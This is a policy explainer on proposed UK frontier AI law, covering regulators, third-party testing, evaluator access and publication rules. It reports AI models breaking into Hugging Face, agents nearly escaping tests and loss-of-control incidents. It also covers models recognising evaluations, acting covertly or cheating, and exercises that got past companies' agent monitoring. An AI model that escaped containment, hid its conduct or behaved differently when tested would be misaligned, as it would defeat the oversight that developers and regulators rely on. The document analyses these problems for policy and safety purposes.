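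The committee made 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The main one was an AI Act with heavier duties for riskier systems. Everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence (reasonable checks to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights) when designing, developing or deploying a system. How much each had to do would depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. The developer of the model that the Coventry logistics company uses to score CVs would also have to check it for discrimination before selling it. At present the developer only has to help with the company's own assessment.

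Some uses of AI would be illegal whatever checks a company had made. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* gives subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data as examples, and Rijo adds software that infers people's emotions. The government would consult the public on the exact list. An Act of Parliament would establish a single oversight body to write codes of practice, set transparency requirements, take up concerns about AI and impose sanctions.

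SCL reports that the government, in its November reply, did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory footing for AISI, and said it would keep the current framework under review. Ministers did not permanently rule out any of the three. The answer on AISI departs most from earlier policy, since the government had planned in 2024 to put the institute on a statutory footing.

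### The business committee's five approaches

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and government officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks later.

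The committee thinks five approaches may be necessary together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies for individuals
- criminal offences for people who misuse models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

Each approach has limits when used alone. Targeted rules, such as the ban on child abuse image generators, cover only dangers lawmakers have already noticed. A general duty to prevent harm also covers new dangers, but leaves companies unsure how much testing is enough. Rights and remedies mostly help people after something has gone wrong. Criminal law may deter hackers, but does little to prevent harm from a model that nobody meant to misuse. A convention could take years and would need the support of the countries where the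 largest developers are based.

SCL reports that the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. That session is unlikely to begin before late 2027, so most of the new duties would probably not apply before 2028, even if ministers agreed to everything the committee asked for.

A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the law. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would hold companies to the resulting limits. It could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control. It could also demand independent checks of safety claims.

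### What the committee found missing

The report lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including two on outsiders' access to models and the verification of safety claims.

**Risk thresholds.** Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds, and each company judges whether its own model has met them, much as the Seoul commitments allow. The committee wants ministers to define unacceptable harms and set the limits, with a right to challenge them. A limit might, for example, prohibit the release of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen.

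**Internal deployment.** Companies use new models themselves before selling them, and a rule that applied only at release would miss any harm done before then. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The committee therefore wants enforceable controls on training, testing, containment and internal use.

**Evidence before release.** Developers would have to produce a safety assessment, open to independent scrutiny, before deploying a high-risk system. They would need a new assessment if the system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. For instance, a developer that gave its shopping agent the power to borrow money would probably need a new one.

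**Incident reports.** A developer whose agent nearly escapes a test may not have to tell anyone in Britain. The committee proposes requiring developers to report both incidents and near misses.

**Open-weight models.** The committee wants stronger safeguards for open-weight models. These safeguards have to apply before release, because nobody can recall a model afterwards. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose low-cost models could spread widely through the British economy.

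**Liability.** The committee wants the law to clarify who is responsible at each point in the supply chain and to give people who are harmed a workable way to get compensation. That could help the Leeds mortgage broker recover money from the developer.

**Whistleblowers.** The former employees said that commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can keep staff quiet. The committee recommended protected channels for raising concerns. A British law could protect an engineer in London fairly easily, but one in San Francisco would depend mainly on American law and on whether the regulator kept their name secret.

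### How the three proposals differ

| | Superintelligence bill | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it would bind | Anyone in the UK who works on superintelligence or its precursors; suppliers of computing power | Everyone in the supply chain, according to their role | Mainly developers of designated high-risk systems |
| Stage of a model's life | From the supply of computing power onwards | Design, development and deployment | Training, internal use, release and later changes |
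| Main powers | Prison, fines, inspections and orders to stop | Banned uses, codes of practice and sanctions | Pausing training, blocking release and suspending services |
| Who would enforce it | The home secretary and the courts | A single AI oversight body | A regulator separate from AISI |

Suppose the Californian developer trains a new model in California, uses it for six months to write its own software, and then sells access to the Leeds broker. The superintelligence bill would probably not affect the developer, because it covers an activity only if a substantial part of it takes place in the UK. Under the human rights committee's plan, the developer would have to check the model for risks such as discrimination, and the broker would have to check the finished chatbot. The business committee's regulator could block the British release if the safety evidence was poor. It would also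 want to know about the six months of internal use, but could do little about them except require that information before allowing the release.

### Objections to the proposals

The superintelligence bill has the least certain boundary. An agent that shut down the electricity grid and evaded the intelligence services might meet the definition without being more intelligent than people in general. The rules on skills are also uncertain, because an improvement is "material" if an expert would call it a meaningful increase in the model's ability. British law already uses broad terms, such as "serious damage" in the Computer Misuse Act, and courts can define them over time. But a developer facing a life sentence needs to know what the bill prohibits before it trains a model, and it would be harsh to leave that to the first few court cases.

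The business committee's approach is safer on this point because its duties would apply to designated systems, so a developer would know whether it was covered. Somebody would still have to choose the criteria for designation, which will be difficult. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. This disagreement is a good reason to let ministers revise the criteria as evidence improves, preferably with Parliament's approval each time.

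Foreign developers are a bigger problem, and the business committee itself describes them as beyond UK jurisdiction. A criminal ban on research in Britain would fall hardest on Google DeepMind, which could avoid it by moving the work to California. ControlAI responds that a domestic ban is a first step towards an international one, and its draft would oblige ministers to seek a treaty. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, which would matter far more if it passed because it would cover most of the leading developers.

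The government used the same argument against an emergency shutdown power. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", because blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This argument holds for a model on a server abroad, but it is a weaker objection to a rule about which models companies may sell in Britain.

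A developer might decide that doing business in Britain was not worth the trouble, especially if the law set risk limits unlike the EU's or the regulator demanded a pause in training, which might delay the model everywhere. Anthropic may be less hostile to such a law than this objection implies. In a November essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A company that supports such laws in general could still object to a British version.

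A new law could also make developers more guarded with AISI. Engineers may speak freely to a tester that cannot punish them. The separate regulator the committee wants would preserve only some of that trust, because the committee also wants AISI's evidence to inform the limits the regulator enforces.

The business committee says AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It based this figure on an OECD estimate that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. The £400 billion corresponds to the top of that range, and the bottom gives only about £120 billion. The OECD was estimating the effect of AI itself, so neither figure measures the costs or benefits of a safety law.

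The committee argues that safeguards would help because people and businesses will not adopt technology they do not trust. This is plausible for small firms such as the Leeds broker, which cannot test a frontier model themselves. It is less clear that a new regulator would make a bank with its own specialists adopt AI faster. The human rights committee also said that its proposals need not compromise growth where AI can be used safely. Neither committee's case depends on growth alone. An estimate that counted only the cost of compliance would also leave out the cost of a serious accident, which could be large.

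### AISI's letter and the Prime Minister's statement

AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of select committee chairs. AISI told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up. It called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that AISI also believed, with high uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

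Burnham was more definite, saying the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He spoke days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Earlier that month the centre had said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail.

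The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants countries to agree:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

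Burnham hopes to put these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact". Britain will chair the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and the group's leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year. The second and third guardrails overlap with the business committee's proposals, but Burnham did not announce a frontier AI bill to put them into British law.

| What Burnham announced | Status in early December 2026 |
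|---|---|
| Four guardrails and the Manchester Compact | Intention; other countries have yet to agree |
| International standards from AISI | Intention; AISI will publish details for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami |
| Openness from developers and testing by AISI | Request; companies can refuse |
| Cabinet committee on AI | A change within government, with no powers over companies |
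| £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review | Spending |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law |
| Amendment on government services | Promise of a review, not of new duties |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Policy document, due on 9 December |

The £500 million covers frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not give AISI's share. AISI's annual budget is already about eight times the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press.

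The United States is also the main obstacle to the compact. The G20 works by consensus, and President Trump has dismissed the idea of international guardrails. Without American support, Burnham might get a general declaration like the one at Bletchley, which would leave each country to decide whether to legislate. The business committee has asked ministers to publish their negotiating objectives by mid-February 2027, three months after its report, and said that pursuing an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The government's reply to the report is due in mid-January.

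## December 2026: how a future law might treat third-party testing

According to SCL, the Commons business committee recommended in its November report that developers of designated high-risk systems should have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access", and that a regulator should be able to order independent verification of the developers' safety claims.

With a right of access, the London testing firm could look for any problem it chose in the Californian developer's model. Verification tests a particular claim, for instance that the model's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a nerve agent. A verifier without access to the model can only check the developer's paperwork, so the second recommendation, on verification, depends on the first, on access.

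The committee also thinks British skill in testing could support a large export industry in AI assurance, meaning testing, auditing or certification that gives others reason to trust claims about an AI system. How much of that industry a law would create depends on its rules on who tests, how deeply and for whom.

### Whether to make testing compulsory

An Act could mention testing and still leave it voluntary. In January 2025, when the government was planning a frontier AI bill, it promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Such an Act would have made AISI harder to close, but a developer could still have refused it access to a model.

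Ministers have not gone further since. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. In the answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan repeated the policy of regulating AI at the point of use and added that AISI's role was to build evidence of the risks.

Two of the largest developers have asked for a legal duty to have models tested by outsiders. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments require frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has also called for mandatory requirements, including independent assessments. It adds that rich companies can more easily afford expensive compulsory tests, so the tests could protect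 OpenAI from smaller rivals. Parliament could limit this effect by applying the duty only to the biggest developers, as OpenAI proposes.

The strictest option is to make testing a condition of release, as it is for medicines. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the human rights committee, made the comparison with medicines in February 2026, saying that no developed country would dream of doing without a medicines regulator (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*).

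A release condition alone would not cover a developer's internal use of a model, which the business committee also wants to control. For this reason, METR, the non-profit evaluator, argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment was not an adequate way to manage AI risk. METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's assessment of the model, which covered deception and sabotage, under 9 July. A regulator could have learned little from either evaluation about the unreleased model that joined Sol in the attack on Hugging Face that month, or about the holes in the network where OpenAI was running both models.

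A law could deal with this by letting a regulator order a test at any time, even when no launch is near. Financial regulators already have a similar power.

### Skilled-person reports in finance

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA or the PRA obtain an expert report on a firm they regulate. The expert, called a skilled person, is usually an accountant, a lawyer or a consultant. The process has four steps:

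1. The regulator tells the firm which questions the report must answer and by when.
2. The firm nominates somebody for the regulator to approve, or the regulator makes the appointment itself.
3. The skilled person investigates, at the firm's expense.
4. The report goes to the regulator, which decides what to do about it.

If the FCA suspected that a bank's AI system was rejecting valid complaints from customers who write poor English, it could order a report on the system by a skilled person. The bank would have to give that person the records and help they reasonably needed, and so would companies that had provided relevant services to the bank. This duty would cover the Californian developer if it supplied the model, although an English court would struggle to enforce it against a company with no presence in Britain.

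The 2025 data protection reforms gave the ICO a similar power to order reports from approved persons. A frontier AI regulator could be given the same power with little new drafting. The regulator would set the question, so the developer could not steer the tester towards the model's strengths. The developer would pay for the report, but the regulator could reject a tester the developer nominated who seemed too friendly to it.

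The FCA and the PRA have two advantages that a new AI regulator would lack. Banks rarely refuse to cooperate because they need the regulators' permission to do business, whereas frontier developers do not need a British licence. The regulators can also draw on large professions with their own qualifications and disciplinary bodies. A power to order reports would not guarantee a test of every new model, because regulators usually order a report after something has worried them.

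### Who may test, and who vouches for them

In September 2025 the technology department, which Burnham later abolished, published a roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, in which it tried to work out what a profession of AI testers would need. Earlier government research had counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, only 84 of which specialised in it. According to the roadmap, customers could not easily tell good testers from bad ones, skilled people were scarce, and testers often could not get the information they needed from the companies they assessed.

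The department considered certifying individual testers, certifying the methods they use, or having a national body accredit firms. It preferred to start with individuals because there were too few settled technical standards for judging firms or methods. It planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills testers should have, and set out what information they need. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, but none of these measures gave testers a right of access.

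In October 2026 the Cabinet Office returned to the subject, calling it AI verification. It said that some of the field's leading organisations are based in Britain, but left the details of its support for later. AISI's planned international standards might supply some of the technical detail that was missing in 2025.

Accreditation would matter much more if a statute gave accredited testers legal rights. A developer could reasonably refuse to give an unknown firm a version of its model without safeguards, but it would have less reason to refuse a firm that a public body had checked. The checks could, however, become too narrow or too expensive. The government's reported plan for a security researchers' defence would have protected only about 300 accredited people, and a similar rule for AI would shut out most academics and many small firms. Parliament could avoid some of this by matching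 the requirements to the work. For example, testers need secure premises and probably a security clearance to test a model's advice on pathogens, but not to check whether it scores CVs fairly.

### Independence when the developer chooses

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and named METR as an example. The writer SE Gyges replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), and argued that METR could not provide a meaningful check because it is too small, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated somebody they were auditing would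 generally have a conflict of interest.

A point in METR's favour is that it depends on donors and takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months. But the field is small and connections between organisations are common, which creates a different problem. AISI is one of METR's donors, and it has asked METR to review AISI's conduct in the July test that went wrong.

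Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's use of Faculty as an evaluator seems hard to reconcile with that standard. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty's staff may do excellent work, but their parent company has a great deal of business with Anthropic at stake.

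A law could set rules for testers like those for company auditors. Listed British companies choose and pay their own auditors, but they must put the work out to tender at least every ten years and change firms at least every 20. Auditors also cannot own shares in their clients. A stronger rule would have developers pay a levy to the regulator, which would then assign the testers. That would remove the tester's reason to please the developer, but the regulator would sometimes send people who do not know the developer's systems. They may need weeks to become useful, so this arrangement would suit a long inspection better than a test in the last ten days before a launch.

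### How deep the access goes

The word "meaningful" in the committee's recommendation needs a definition. So does "appropriate" access in the EU's code, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. They say that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. To help regulators and developers be specific, they distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing.

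For the model itself, the possibilities run roughly as follows:

| Access | What the tester can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Ask questions and read the answers, like a customer | Abilities that the safeguards conceal |
| Safeguards off | Measure what the model could do for somebody who defeated its safeguards | Why it behaves as it does |
| Weights and internal activity | Retrain the model, or study what happens inside it | How the developer trained and uses it |
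| Internal records | Read training data, monitoring logs and incident reports, and question staff | Whatever nobody recorded |

The last row does not strictly follow from the others, since a tester could read a developer's incident reports without having access to the weights. For a claim such as "our staff would notice if an agent misbehaved", the records are probably more useful than access to the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

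Testers working inside a company can find things that outside tests would miss. METR's publications include two exercises, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October, in which people spent three weeks trying to get past the company's systems for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities each time.

A lack of time can limit a tester as much as a lack of permission. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often missed key details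 or was overconfident.

A list of access types in a statute would soon be out of date. The statute might do better to copy section 166 and entitle the tester to whatever they reasonably need to answer the regulator's question, with a minimum period for the work. Developers would argue about what was reasonable, so somebody would have to settle disputes within days.

### METR at Anthropic, and OpenAI's four assessors

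The arrangements of autumn 2026 show what developers will accept without a law. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose pledges included outside assessment. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also followed Dario Amodei of Anthropic in promising evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details when the question justifies it, after an internal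 check. The company encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

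Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, and is developing three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier.

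OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.
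- Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

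Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would discourage the kind of engineer the business committee wants to protect as a whistleblower. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

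The table sets these arrangements beside the older ones.

| | AISI | Skilled person in finance | EU code | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company refuse? | Yes | No | A signatory can in two cases | Yes | Yes |
| Who chooses the tester? | AISI is a state body | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | By negotiation | Whatever help the report reasonably needs | "Appropriate" to the test | Close to that of staff who assess risk | Selected models, records and people |
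| Publication | AISI publishes a selection | Normally none | Some evaluators may publish, after a limited delay | METR decides, with narrow redactions | Assessors publish, with redactions |
| After a bad result | The developer decides | The regulator can act | The AI Office can act | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |

METR has the deepest access of any AI tester in the table, and a skilled person has the strongest legal backing. No arrangement yet combines the two. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

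### Who may publish

Control over publication was the hardest part of the autumn negotiations. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people who told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could say on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with at least some evaluators. Anthropic said the account did not describe all its discussions accurately, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

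Developers have legitimate secrets to protect. The amount of computing power that went into a training method, for example, may be very valuable to a competitor, but readers may also need it to judge whether a model is becoming dangerous. If a developer alone decides what is secret, it can remove an embarrassing passage and call it commercially sensitive. According to the article, some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

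Developers can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting it. In its review of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had never published, such as an internal survey of how staff used its models, and METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was justified.

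A statute could require the full report to go to the regulator in every case and let the developer propose cuts only to the public version. The regulator would read both versions and could reject a cut that hid a risk. A common format for reports would also help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under it, developers would explain what each test measured, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Readers could then notice when a reassuring score came from an easy test.

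Publication also creates a legal risk for developers, because a candid report can become evidence against them. The week OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control. A company's lawyers will consider such lawsuits when they decide what to show an assessor, but they would not have that choice if a law made access compulsory.

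### Safe harbour against secrecy and security

Most outside testers will never work inside a developer such as Anthropic, so they test models as customers, under terms that may forbid testing. A safe harbour is a legal or contractual promise that nobody will sue, prosecute or cut off testers who follow set rules. The EU code asks developers to make such a promise to some evaluators. The nearest British equivalent is the defence for testing whether models can produce illegal images, which is not yet in use.

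Developers have good reasons to want limits on outside testing. A developer can use a method for defeating its model's safeguards to fix the flaw, but criminals can use the same method until it does. A workable rule might protect testers who register beforehand, keep away from other people's systems and personal data, and tell the developer about a serious flaw some weeks before publishing it. It should not excuse a tester whose agent escapes onto the internet and attacks a retailer, for example, because the retailer never agreed to take part.

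Security is a harder objection to answer when the tester receives a model without safeguards. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for publicly available models, and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed they obtained nothing sensitive. The London firm would be a much easier target than a developer with a large security department, and anyone who stole its access to an unrestricted model would face no safeguards. One answer is for outside testers to work only on the developer's machines, as METR's team at Anthropic does.

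Other precautions could make the tests worse. The Indian Express reports that negotiators discussed having the developer's employees observe evaluators, and stopping evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer might deter an employee from speaking freely. Restricting evaluators to one company at a time would be difficult, since METR already works for both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR keeps separate teams, which achieves some of the same purpose.

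### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural testing relies on the model acting the same way afterwards. This has become doubtful because models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, into tests and ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while human readers scored 0.92. The models in that study are now old, and their successors are far more capable.

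Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users, and the rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered its written reasoning to make it more aware of this, it behaved better, and when they made it less aware, it behaved worse. Some of the improvement may therefore have happened because the model thought it was being tested.

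Models may also learn to hide what they do. AISI has studied "cheating", in which a model breaks or goes beyond the rules of its task. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve.

Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and cut a diesel engine's pollution during the test. An AI model could come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because training that rewards good test results may also reward recognising tests. That makes it harder to prove that a developer cheated, and a law that punished only deliberate cheating would miss most of the problem.

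This is a serious problem for any legal pass mark. Suppose the regulations allowed a model to be sold if it took severely harmful actions in fewer than 1% of simulated runs. A model that took such actions in 5% of real tasks, but recognised four-fifths of the simulations and took none in those, would score exactly 1%. With slightly better recognition it would pass. A developer that kept training its model until it passed might only be teaching it to recognise the simulations.

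Pass marks are less vulnerable when they measure whether a model *can* do something dangerous, because a model that completes a 32-step attack on a network has shown that it can. A low score proves less, since the model might have held back. Regulations could therefore require precautions when a model scores highly on a dangerous ability, but never accept a low score or good behaviour as enough to show that a model is safe. To judge safety, a regulator would also need evidence from outside staged tests, such as logs of how the developer's own staff used the model. One claim that Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use, which an outsider can check only with access to internal records.

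### What follows a bad result

The business committee wants its regulator, not the developer, to make the final decision after a bad test result. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, the Associated Press reports. Nobody in Britain had the power to order that delay or extend it.

A statute should probably not ban a model automatically after one failed test. Tests produce false alarms. For example, a model may fail a test about dangerous viruses by giving advice that is already in textbooks. The tester would report the result, and the regulator would give the developer a short time to dispute it or propose a fix. If the danger seemed immediate, the regulator could suspend the service first and hear the developer's case afterwards. Developers would need a right of appeal to a tribunal, particularly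 because a few weeks' delay can cost them hundreds of millions of pounds in sales.

### AISI as tester or regulator

Proposals differ on who should take those decisions. A Labour politician wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that AISI was "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because it already has the technical expertise. In a Commons debate in December 2025, an MP asked for independent oversight and a stronger statutory remit for AISI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The business committee preferred a separate regulator.

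The main argument for using AISI is that few specialists can judge whether a test of a frontier model was any good, and a new regulator would have to hire them from AISI, the developers or the small group of outside evaluators. Existing regulators are also short of money. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the human rights committee that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a cut of 35%. She and representatives of the ICO and Ofcom wanted a body to coordinate their work, not a single AI regulator above them.

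One argument against making AISI the regulator is that developers would be more guarded with it if it could punish them. It would also be judging its own work, which would have been awkward after its agents attacked real people's projects in July. A separate regulator therefore seems better, provided that it employs enough specialists to assess AISI's recommendations for itself. Without them, it would approve whatever AISI recommended, and the public would be paying for a second body that added no independent judgement.

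### What each design would change

Parliament could combine these choices in many ways, but four designs cover most of what politicians and companies have proposed.

| Design | Developer in California | Deployer in Leeds | Tester in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI in statute, testing still voluntary | Can refuse; knows what AISI may do with its secrets | Little change | No new access |
| Regulator can order a report | Must cooperate and pay when ordered | May have to answer questions about its chatbot | Paid work, if the regulator approves it |
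| Independent testing before release | Cannot sell the model in Britain without it | May wait longer for new models, and gets more evidence about them | Steady demand, probably with accreditation |
| Access and safe harbour for accredited testers | Must tolerate tests it did not choose | Learns of more faults after launch | Can choose what to investigate |

The first design would change the least for the developer. An Act might require AISI to keep commercial secrets and limit its power to share findings, which might make some developers more willing to cooperate. The mortgage broker would still rely largely on the developer's word when choosing a model.

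A power to order reports would cost a well-behaved developer nothing in most years. If the regulator heard that a model was giving dangerous financial advice, it could commission a report on it, and the broker might have to hand over its chatbot's records. In return, the broker might get an independent account of a fault in a product it did not build, something it cannot obtain now. It could show this account to the FCA or use it in a claim against the developer, but only if the law let the regulator publish the report or share it with customers.

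If third-party testing were a condition of release, the developer would have to book testers months ahead and keep the model stable while they worked, since a late change could mean restarting the tests. The broker would need a plan in case a regulator suspended the model behind its chatbot, perhaps a second supplier or a few more human advisers. It would still have to test the chatbot itself, because no general test of the model would cover mortgage advice.

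Compulsory testing might help the London firm less than it expects, because large consultancies would compete for the same work and could more easily afford insurance, secure premises and accreditation. If developers chose their own testers, many would pick a well-known name. A firm of eight people might do better under the fourth design, with cheap accreditation for low-risk work and a safe harbour that stopped the Californian company from closing its account. It could then spend a fortnight asking the model, in bad English, for mortgage advice, and publish its findings without the developer's permission. But nobody would have to pay for that work, so the firm would still need a grant or a client.
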